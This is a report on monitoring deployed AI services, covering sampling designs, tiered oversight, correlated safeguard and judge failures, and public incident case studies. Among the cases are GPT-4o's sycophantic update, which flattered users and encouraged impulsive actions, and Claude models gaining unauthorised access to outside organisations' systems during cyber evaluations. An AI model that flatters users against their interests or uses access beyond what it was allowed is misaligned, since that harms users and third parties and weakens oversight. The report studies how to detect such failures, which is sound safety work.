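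Because of the weighting, a score that gets worse makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the example service's score became no better than chance and the operator kept the same split, the standard error would rise to 0.035 points, slightly higher than for a simple random sample. Trying a mediocre score is therefore low-risk, as long as the operator keeps judging unmarked traffic. Pinterest's own gain is harder to estimate, because the company keeps its violation rates confidential and the paper demonstrates the sampling method on simulated data.

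For some kinds of violation, Meta also samples more heavily in places where they are more likely. It still finds too few cases of the rarest kinds to publish more than an upper limit on how common they are.

### Triggered sampling

An operator can also judge more conversations for a time after a warning. Makers and buyers of physical goods have used similar rules for decades. A buyer receives goods in batches called lots, inspects a random sample from each, and refuses a lot if its sample contains too many defective items. ISO's current international standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1, 2026), includes *switching rules* that change how strict the inspection is. The table compares SQC Online's summary of these rules, *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, with an older version in the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by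 Attributes* (1963).

| Change | ISO 2859-1 | US standard, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 refusals in 5 or fewer consecutive lots | 2 refusals in 5 consecutive lots |
| Tightened to normal | 5 acceptances in a row | 5 acceptances in a row |
| Normal to reduced | A running score of at least 30, built up from good results | 10 acceptances in a row, few defects in total, steady production and official approval |
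| Reduced to normal | 1 refusal | 1 refusal, or irregular production |
| Stop inspecting and demand improvement | 5 refusals on tightened inspection | 10 lots in a row on tightened inspection |

By design, a supplier has to deliver a long run of good lots to earn reduced inspection, and a single bad lot ends it. The buyer also sets the rules in advance, so nobody has to argue for more inspection after each bad result.

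The example service could treat each day's conversations as a lot and use triggers like these:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model version or new standing instructions | Judge 10,000 conversations a day instead of 1,000 for seven days |
| Coverage falls half a point below the previous week's average | Judge 1,000 of the unchecked conversations each day until coverage recovers |
| The flag rate moves by more than 5% from the same weekday's average | Judge 10,000 conversations a day for three days, including flagged and unflagged ones |

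If a release doubled the fault rate, the larger sample would cut the cumulative-sum test's delay from eight days to about 31 hours, and the extra serious faults before the alarm from about 8,000 to 1,300. With one release a month, the operator would judge 93,000 conversations a month, compared with 300,000 if the higher sampling rate were permanent. Checking the judge's flags would still take a person about nine hours a day during the seven days at the higher rate.

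The triggers come mostly from telemetry and the release schedule because switching based only on sampled results is slow for rare faults. Suppose a day counts as bad when the judge finds at least four serious faults in 1,000 conversations. Even if the fault rate doubled, only about 15% of five-day periods would include two bad days.

Extra sampling can also distort a monthly fault rate. Suppose the rate is 0.2% during the seven days after a release and 0.1% on the other 23 days. Pooling all 93,000 judgements gives 0.175%, because most of them come from the week after the release. Averaging the daily rates gives the correct figure, 0.123%.

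The comparison with factory inspection has limits. Tightened inspection usually keeps the same sample size and tolerates fewer defects, whereas an AI operator needs a larger sample to find out what has changed. A buyer can also reject a batch before using it, but by the time an operator judges a conversation, the user has already read it. The closest equivalent to rejecting a batch is rolling back a release.

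Other provisions also suit AI monitoring. ISO tells users to apply the standard separately to each production process. By that reasoning, good results from one model version should not justify reduced sampling of the next. The Department of Defense applied the switching rules separately to each class of defect, so good results on minor defects could not reduce inspection for major ones. It could also require a supplier to inspect every item for defects likely to endanger people. Similarly, an operator might have a model check all traffic for catastrophic faults.

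### Monitoring tiers in R-BED

An operator with dozens of mechanisms also has to decide how closely to watch each one. *R-BED* (Srivastava, preprint, 5 November 2026) proposes sorting possible routes to harm into four tiers. For each route, the operator judges how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, how well tests support the safeguards, how current the evidence is, and whether anyone would detect the harm in time. The first rule that applies in a fixed list then determines the tier.

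| Tier | Main cases | Check of signals | Human review | Retest of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Serious harm, with unproven safeguards, old evidence or slow detection | Daily | Weekly | Monthly |
| T2 | Serious harm, with verified safeguards, current evidence and fast detection | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly |
| T3 | Moderate harm | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year |
| T4 | Most other cases | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly |

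Under these rules, a route to severe or irreversible harm never falls below T2, no matter how good the safeguards are. The example service's crisis notice would stay in the top two tiers even after years without a known failure.

Tiers can be circular, because people find problems where they look and then use those problems to decide where to look next. Srivastava therefore reserves part of the budget for random audits, chosen regardless of tier, but doesn't specify how large the reserve should be. The 7,800 unmarked conversations in the guided sample serve the same purpose. If the budget runs out, the operator must list the unmonitored routes for a governance committee and may not quietly move them to a lower tier. The absence of warnings from an unmonitored route counts as "unresolved", not as evidence of safety.

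All of this is a proposal. Srivastava states that nobody has tested whether the tiers prevent more harm than monitoring everything equally or focusing on the most frequent problems. Srivastava expects the tiers to do no better, or worse, in some settings. The worked example, a customer-service agent that issues refunds, uses invented figures, and the accompanying script only reproduces its arithmetic. The published software does not include the tier rules.

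The suggested frequencies are also illustrative, and monthly retests look too rare for a busy chatbot, where an undetected classifier failure does harm every day. The ranking of risks may be more useful than the frequencies.

### Turning sampled faults into tests and telemetry

So far, telemetry has guided the sampling, but the operator should also use faults found in samples to improve the daily checks. Suppose a judge finds the reply that approved a double dose of paracetamol, and a pharmacist confirms the fault. The operator can use that fault in several ways.

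The operator can write known-answer tests based on the fault. Some can use other remedies or wordings, or mention the two medicines many messages apart. The tests can also include harmless cases, such as a cold remedy without paracetamol.

If engineers then add a safeguard that looks up the ingredients whenever a user mentions two medicines, the service should record whether it called the safeguard and whether the lookup finished. Engineers can use these telemetry fields and a separate count of conversations that mention two medicines to calculate the share of those conversations the safeguard covered.

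If the existing classifier should have caught a fault, the operator may prefer to change its threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raises the classifier's sensitivity to prohibited content from 90% to 95% but lowers its specificity from 99% to 98%. Each day, it would catch 500 more of the 10,000 prohibited conversations and wrongly flag 9,900 more sound ones. That might be acceptable if a flag only adds a helpline number to the reply, but probably not if it blocks the conversation.

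The operator then needs to know whether the repair worked. If this kind of overdose advice occurs in 50 conversations a day, or 0.005% of the total, the judge would have to check about 60,000 random conversations and find no faults to provide good evidence of improvement. At 1,000 checks a day, that takes two months. The new telemetry field shortens the wait because the judge can sample only conversations that mention two medicines. If there are 10,000 of these a day and they include all 50 faults, about 600 clean judgements would be enough.

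Srivastava adds two rules for this process, also untested. When the possible harm is serious, the team that made a repair cannot also verify it. Nobody may close a case until it has led to at least one change in the evaluation, such as adding a test or withdrawing old evidence that the failure has discredited.

### Failures that affect both layers

Two layers provide less protection than they appear to if one failure can disable both. Suppose the example service's status records and conversation logs pass through the same pipeline, and it loses all data from one region, about 100,000 conversations a day. If both counts in the coverage ratio come from that pipeline, they shrink together:

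882,000 completed ÷ 900,000 eligible = 98.0%

The judge samples the remaining 900,000 conversations and finds nothing unusual. Both results look normal, but neither includes data from the missing region. A count sent from the gateway by a separate route would show 1,000,000 eligible conversations and lower the coverage figure to 88.2%.

A pipeline can also damage records without losing them. If it cuts off conversations above a certain length, the judge will miss faults that build up over many replies. The operator can test for this by planting a long conversation, checking that all of it reaches the sampling pool, and then removing it.

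The other shared failure arises when the same model is used as both the safeguard and the judge. The example service's classifier misses 1,000 of the 10,000 prohibited conversations each day. Suppose the operator uses a judge with 90% sensitivity to check everything the classifier passed.

| Relation between the errors | Misses the judge finds | Misses nobody finds | Classifier's apparent sensitivity |
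|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 900 | 100 | 91% |
| The judge misses half of what the classifier missed | 500 | 500 | 95% |
| Identical | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

The last column divides the 9,000 conversations the classifier caught by all the prohibited conversations found. When the classifier and the judging model make identical errors, a classifier that misses a tenth of prohibited content appears perfect, and judging more conversations with the same model would not correct this.

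If the operator doesn't know how the errors are related, probability theory gives only wide limits. For a safeguard that misses a share *a* of problems and a judge that misses a share *b*:

larger of 0 and (*a* + *b* − 1) ≤ share missed by both ≤ smaller of *a* and *b*

If each check misses 10% of problems, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Srivastava recommends using these limits unless a test has shown that the two checks fail independently. A judge model from another developer may help, but models trained on similar text can have the same gaps, so people should label a random sample that includes conversations both models passed.

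The question is becoming more practical as companies use AI for both jobs. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company is deploying more advanced AI to enforce its content rules and using AI to help measure how much prohibited content people see. The same model does not necessarily do both, but readers of Meta's next figures would need to know how much the two systems have in common and how often people check content that both passed.

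### An experiment on an unreliable agent system

A broken system can also hide the faults that sampled assessment looks for. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested what monitors could find in an early-stage AI system for financial audits. They created sets of ten files, such as invoices and bank statements, for 120 fictional manufacturing companies. Twenty companies had only a clean set. The other 100 had a clean set and a copy with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched date. The system processed all 220 sets.

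The system had two known defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents never received the other documents. The system reported no errors in any document, including those in which the team had planted errors.

The monitors used fixed rules and statistics, with no model judges. Some searched within a run for unusual documents, some compared runs, and one checked whether the system had processed every required file. They produced 10,453 findings, but these did not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, because the wrong invoice template produced the same findings in both.

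| Type of monitor | Findings | Sent to people | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one run | 10,136 | 0 | The invoice template applied to every document |
| Comparison between runs | 97 | 23 | Incomplete extraction or unusual timing in some runs |
| Missing files | 220 | 220 | Hidden files that doubled the expected count |
| Total | 10,453 | 243 | |

Boston and colleagues emphasise that sorting the findings by severity reduced the number for people to review by a factor of 43. But 220 of the 243 that remained were artefacts of the simulation, which counted hidden macOS files as missing documents. The rules also sent the findings about the invoice template, a real defect that affected every run, to automatic tracking with no human review. The reduction in workload is therefore weak evidence that people saw the right problems. A simple improvement would be to show a person one example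 of every finding that repeats across all runs.

The pattern of the findings was more informative. The main within-run monitor produced about 46 findings in every run, and this consistency pointed to a defect in how the system was built. Findings that appeared in only some runs were more likely to depend on the case. An operator can make this distinction without knowing the correct answers, and could use it to repair broken connections before paying for quality judgements.

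The experiment doesn't show that sampled assessment would have failed, because no judge read the documents. A competent auditor might have spotted many of the planted errors. The result also comes from one system whose main defects affected every document in the same way. Boston and colleagues expect a defect that affects only some inputs, such as long documents, to hide errors only in those inputs. They also predict that monitors like these will begin to detect individual errors once engineers have repaired the connections, but they have not yet followed a system through that stage.

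## Recorded failures and the layer that could show them

Companies sometimes publish accounts of how their own AI systems failed. Outsiders can rarely verify the dates and figures, and the companies seldom say which check would have revealed the fault sooner. Readers therefore mostly have to infer from the published facts which monitoring layer could have done so.

### Three faults in Claude's servers in 2025

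In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate, and it found three separate bugs, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

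The first bug began on 5 August, when the service started sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change caused more of them to be misrouted. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on 18 September.

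The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. Some answers to English questions contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. As Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status*, the company had earlier reported a fault that affected two Opus models for 56.5 hours. That may be the same fault, since the corruption affected those models from 25 to 28 August.

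In the third case, new code for choosing each token triggered a hidden bug in the compiler for the TPU chips, which sometimes made the service discard the most probable next token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic removed the code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It removed the code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the same bug.

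Anthropic reports that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the first bug had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected repeatedly because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Anthropic doesn't report how many answers got worse.

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, made spot checks, and tried the change on a small group. Anthropic said its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

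A record of each request's length and the type of server that answered it could have exposed the first bug on its first day, without anyone having to judge an answer. Routing isn't a safety mechanism, but the same kind of status record works for both. The record would have helped only if somebody had already decided that short requests should never reach the long-text servers.

Sampled assessment alone would probably have been slow to detect the misrouting. If a judge marked 5% of ordinary answers and 25% of misrouted ones as bad, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall share of bad answers from 5% to only 5.16%. The operator would need about 147,000 judged answers for an 80% chance of detecting that rise, testing against a known normal rate at the 5% significance level. In the worst hour, about 420 would be enough. But if the operator also recorded which type of server produced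 each answer, comparing about 50 answers from each type would reveal the difference in either period.

The other two bugs needed different checks. A simple program can search every English reply for characters from unexpected alphabets, and Anthropic has added tests for this to its deployment process. For the discarded tokens, the best check was probably a known-answer test that ran the same inputs many times on the live servers and compared the results with a reliable implementation's. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working implementations from broken ones, and it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

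### Claude Code's decline in 2026

Users complained again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. This time the company could confirm immediately that its API and the servers behind it were working properly, possibly because of the previous year's improvements. The new faults were in the software that prepares requests before they reach the servers.

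| Change | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The software kept removing it on every later turn |
| An instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | The quality of code fell |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering the setting because Claude sometimes thought for so long at the higher one that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. A configuration fingerprint would have matched, because managers had approved the new setting, and a quality sample would have confirmed a loss the company already expected. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind, so it needed their opinion more than another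 measurement.

The second change was meant to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, a bug made the software keep removing it on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude increasingly forgot why it had chosen its earlier actions. The code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and internal use. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

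Status telemetry could have caught this bug if it had recorded how often the software removed reasoning in each session. Under the design, a second removal without another idle hour would have been an error. The removals also prevented the service from reusing text it had already processed, so a chart of reuse in resumed sessions might have shown a sharp fall on 26 March. Anthropic believes this loss of reuse is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The records would have had to come from customers' sessions, because Anthropic's staff often used different versions of the program.

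The third change limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final replies. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the later investigation, staff removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. They withdrew the instruction immediately.

InfoQ (2026) attributes this miss to too narrow a set of evaluations, but a 3% drop is also hard to separate from chance. If a model solves 80% of tasks with the old instructions and 77% with the new ones, an operator testing each version on a separate set of tasks would need about 2,900 tasks per set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both versions on the same tasks would require fewer.

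Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, and as an outsider she couldn't draw a random sample of Claude Code's users. Still, her audit suggests that records of what an agent does, such as how often it reads before it edits, can reveal a decline without a judge scoring each session.

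### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

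OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days. OpenAI didn't say how many conversations were sycophantic. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, but not all of them would have used this model or received a harmful reply.

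Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

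Status telemetry would have shown nothing unusual, because OpenAI had deployed the model it intended to. Sampled assessment is suited to catching this kind of failure, but only if its written criteria include sycophancy. If the update had doubled the share of sycophantic replies from 5% to 10%, judging only about 185 replies would have given an 80% chance of detecting the change.

A second weakness was that the release test had the same flaw as the training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and it used the same kind of ratings to evaluate the model in the trial with users. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, so a larger trial would only have made the wrong result more statistically certain. An independent check would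 have needed judges other than the users the model was flattering.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) disclosed that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. For example, the model might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. In some other cases, a classifier let through content it should have blocked, usually because it underestimated the content's severity.

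OpenAI published the statement after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports on a lawsuit by a California couple, Maria and Matt Raine, who say ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness over time, but gave no starting date, number of affected conversations, or description of the check that first revealed it.

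Status telemetry had little to record here. OpenAI says it builds the hotline referral into the model's behaviour, so the service has no separate component whose calls and failures it could count. The blocking classifier is a separate component, but when it underestimated the severity of a reply, the record would have looked like any other completed check.

An operator could have found the weakness by planting long test conversations or by judging whole conversations from real traffic, but random sampling would have been very slow. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 needs a crisis referral and one in 20 of those is long. A judge who read 1,000 random conversations a day would then see a long one that needed a referral about once every 200 days. To find enough of them, the operator would have to sample by length and by signs of distress, which a program can easily record.

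OpenAI has changed its safeguards several times since. In September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. It updated the default model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Later that month, OpenAI claimed over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. It also estimated that the update had cut undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm in real traffic by 65%.

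The second figure is more relevant to users, but it depends on judgements that experts often disagree on. Clinicians agreed in 71% to 77% of cases when rating replies as desirable or undesirable. If two raters use each label equally often overall, 77% agreement gives a κ of at most 0.54, below the "substantial" level that Arawjo recommends before relying on a model judge. The cases were unusually hard, so agreement may be higher on ordinary traffic.

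The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 extend the protection to risks that emerge across separate conversations. OpenAI reports that in internal tests of such cases with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A reviewer could use the summaries to find related conversations, but should then read the originals, because an error in a summary could mislead the model and the reviewer in the same way.

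### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok has a version that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed that bot's standing instructions without authorisation. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The person bypassed the company's code review, and xAI didn't identify them. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa.

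xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. IT-Online reports that after the May incident xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to work on bad answers around the clock.

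A configuration fingerprint is well suited to detecting this fault. A monitor that compared the live instructions with the approved text every 30 seconds could have raised an alarm within a minute or two, before anyone read a reply. A team other than the one that edits the instructions would have to control the approved fingerprint. Otherwise, someone able to avoid the review could probably have replaced the fingerprint too.

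The next failure came less than eight weeks later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds into the Grok bot. According to the company's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update unexpectedly restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

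Publishing the instructions could not have prevented this if, as xAI says, the old ones arrived by another route. A fingerprint of the published file would still have matched. To detect the change, a monitor would need to fingerprint all the fixed text the service sends to the model, leaving out the user's post. The fingerprint would then have changed even though nobody expected the update to alter the instructions.

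Musk gave another explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which points to manipulation by users. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July holiday weekend, before Grok's antisemitic posts, to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. If that approved change was an important cause, the fingerprint would have matched throughout, and only an assessment of Grok's replies could have exposed the problem.

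Such an assessment would have been unusually easy, because Grok's replies on X are public and raise fewer privacy concerns than private chats. Before an update, xAI could also have sent the bot a fixed set of provocative posts and compared its replies with those of the previous version. The number of harmful replies in either incident is unknown, so we cannot calculate how many a random sample would have contained.

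### Evaluations without the assumed isolation

Developers use environments that are supposed to be cut off from the internet to test how well their models can attack computer systems. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that some of these environments had been connected to the internet, and that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

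Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew of the misconfiguration. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything.

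The instructions to the model in each evaluation stated that it had no internet access. Like the light at Three Mile Island, that statement reflected what people had intended. Anthropic names three checks that would have helped reveal the problem sooner: validating every possible internet connection before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly.

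A known-answer test could do much of the validation. Before each evaluation, a program inside the environment would try to contact a harmless outside server belonging to the operator. If the program reached the server, the environment would not be isolated and the evaluation should not start. A failed attempt would rule out only the connections the program had tried, so the operator would also need a record of outgoing traffic from the edge of the network. Both checks take little time or compute, and neither depends on what the model does.

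Sampling transcripts for harm would have been a poor substitute. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six that caused incidents, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. A reviewer who looked for any sign of an internet connection might have found the problem sooner, because other runs may also have had access without causing an incident.

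### Silent failures in public reports

In the August 2026 study of silent failures, Bajaj tried to measure how often monitoring misses a failure altogether. A failure is silent when every measurement in use stays within its healthy range. The study's abstract refers to 50 real-world incidents, but 14 of them are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised patterns from businesses and left out of the main figure. The other 36 come from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, companies' own accounts and press reports. At least one of these sources, the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, concerns a system that few people would call AI.

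Bajaj labelled each of the 36 incidents on seven points, including type, severity and how people detected it, and found that 19 (53%) were silent.

| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |

Without the five evaluation failures, which are silent by definition, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, 19 of 36 would be compatible with a true share from about 35% to 70%.

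The labels have had little independent checking. An engineer at Meta also labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure in all of them, but no second person checked which incidents were silent. That label is open to interpretation, because Bajaj defines a silent failure in one passage as one that people discover weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, but leaves the delay out of the definition in another. If the median detection time of 72 hours covers all 36 public incidents, at most half of them took weeks to detect, so Bajaj seems to have applied the second definition, at least in some cases.

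The two definitions can classify incidents like those at xAI differently. If no alert fired and the public noticed Grok's replies within hours, the incident is silent under the second definition but not the first. OpenAI's sycophantic update is also hard to classify, because the signals the company monitored included user feedback, which might count in the study as either monitoring or complaints.

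Relying on public reports could bias the figure in either direction. Failures that an alert catches quickly seldom lead to lawsuits or public accounts, so the true share of silent failures could be well below 53%. But failures that nobody has noticed are also missing, and because all of them are silent, including them would raise the share. Bajaj acknowledges that the dataset over-represents severe incidents and those in finance and law. The study is reasonable evidence that serious failures often escape monitoring, but 53% isn't an estimate of how often that happens in AI systems generally.

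### The cases by layer

The same selection bias affects the cases in this section. Most became public because users noticed them, so they can't show which layer catches more failures in ordinary operation.

A review in hindsight also can't prove that a layer would have caught a fault at a realistic sampling rate. For most of the cases, nobody has published the rate of bad answers, so the calculations above assume one. Choosing the right record or criterion is also much easier once the cause is known. An operator who watched 200 measurements, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, would have had an average of two false alarms a day to investigate, and might have looked into those before a real warning about routing. The last column below is therefore a judgement about where evidence of each fault would have appeared.

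| Case | Duration | Known extent | How it came to light | Layer that could have shown it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | 30 days until the fix | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at the peak | User reports | Status telemetry on routing |
| Claude: stray characters, 2025 | 8 days | Unknown | Investigation after user reports | An automatic check of all replies |
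| Claude: discarded tokens, 2025 | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | Unknown | Investigation and user reports | Repeated known-answer tests |
| Claude Code: less reasoning, 2026 | 34 days | The default setting for two models | User feedback | Neither: Anthropic expected some loss |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | Sessions resumed after an hour | User feedback | Status telemetry on removals |
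| Claude Code: brevity instruction, 2026 | 4 days | A 3% drop on one evaluation | A broader evaluation | Sampled assessment or a broader fixed test |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy, 2025 | About 5 days | All users of the updated model | Early monitoring and user feedback | Sampled assessment with a criterion for sycophancy |
| ChatGPT: weaker safeguards in long conversations | Unknown | Unknown | Not disclosed | Sampled assessment of whole conversations, with long known-answer tests |
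| Grok: unauthorised instructions, May 2025 | Less than two days | Unknown | Apparently public replies | Status telemetry: a fingerprint of the instructions |
| Grok: old instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | Unknown | Apparently public replies | A fingerprint of all fixed text, or sampled assessment if the approved wording was to blame |
| Anthropic: missing isolation, 2026 | About three months or more | 6 of 141,006 runs reviewed | A review of transcripts | A known-answer test of isolation, with network records |
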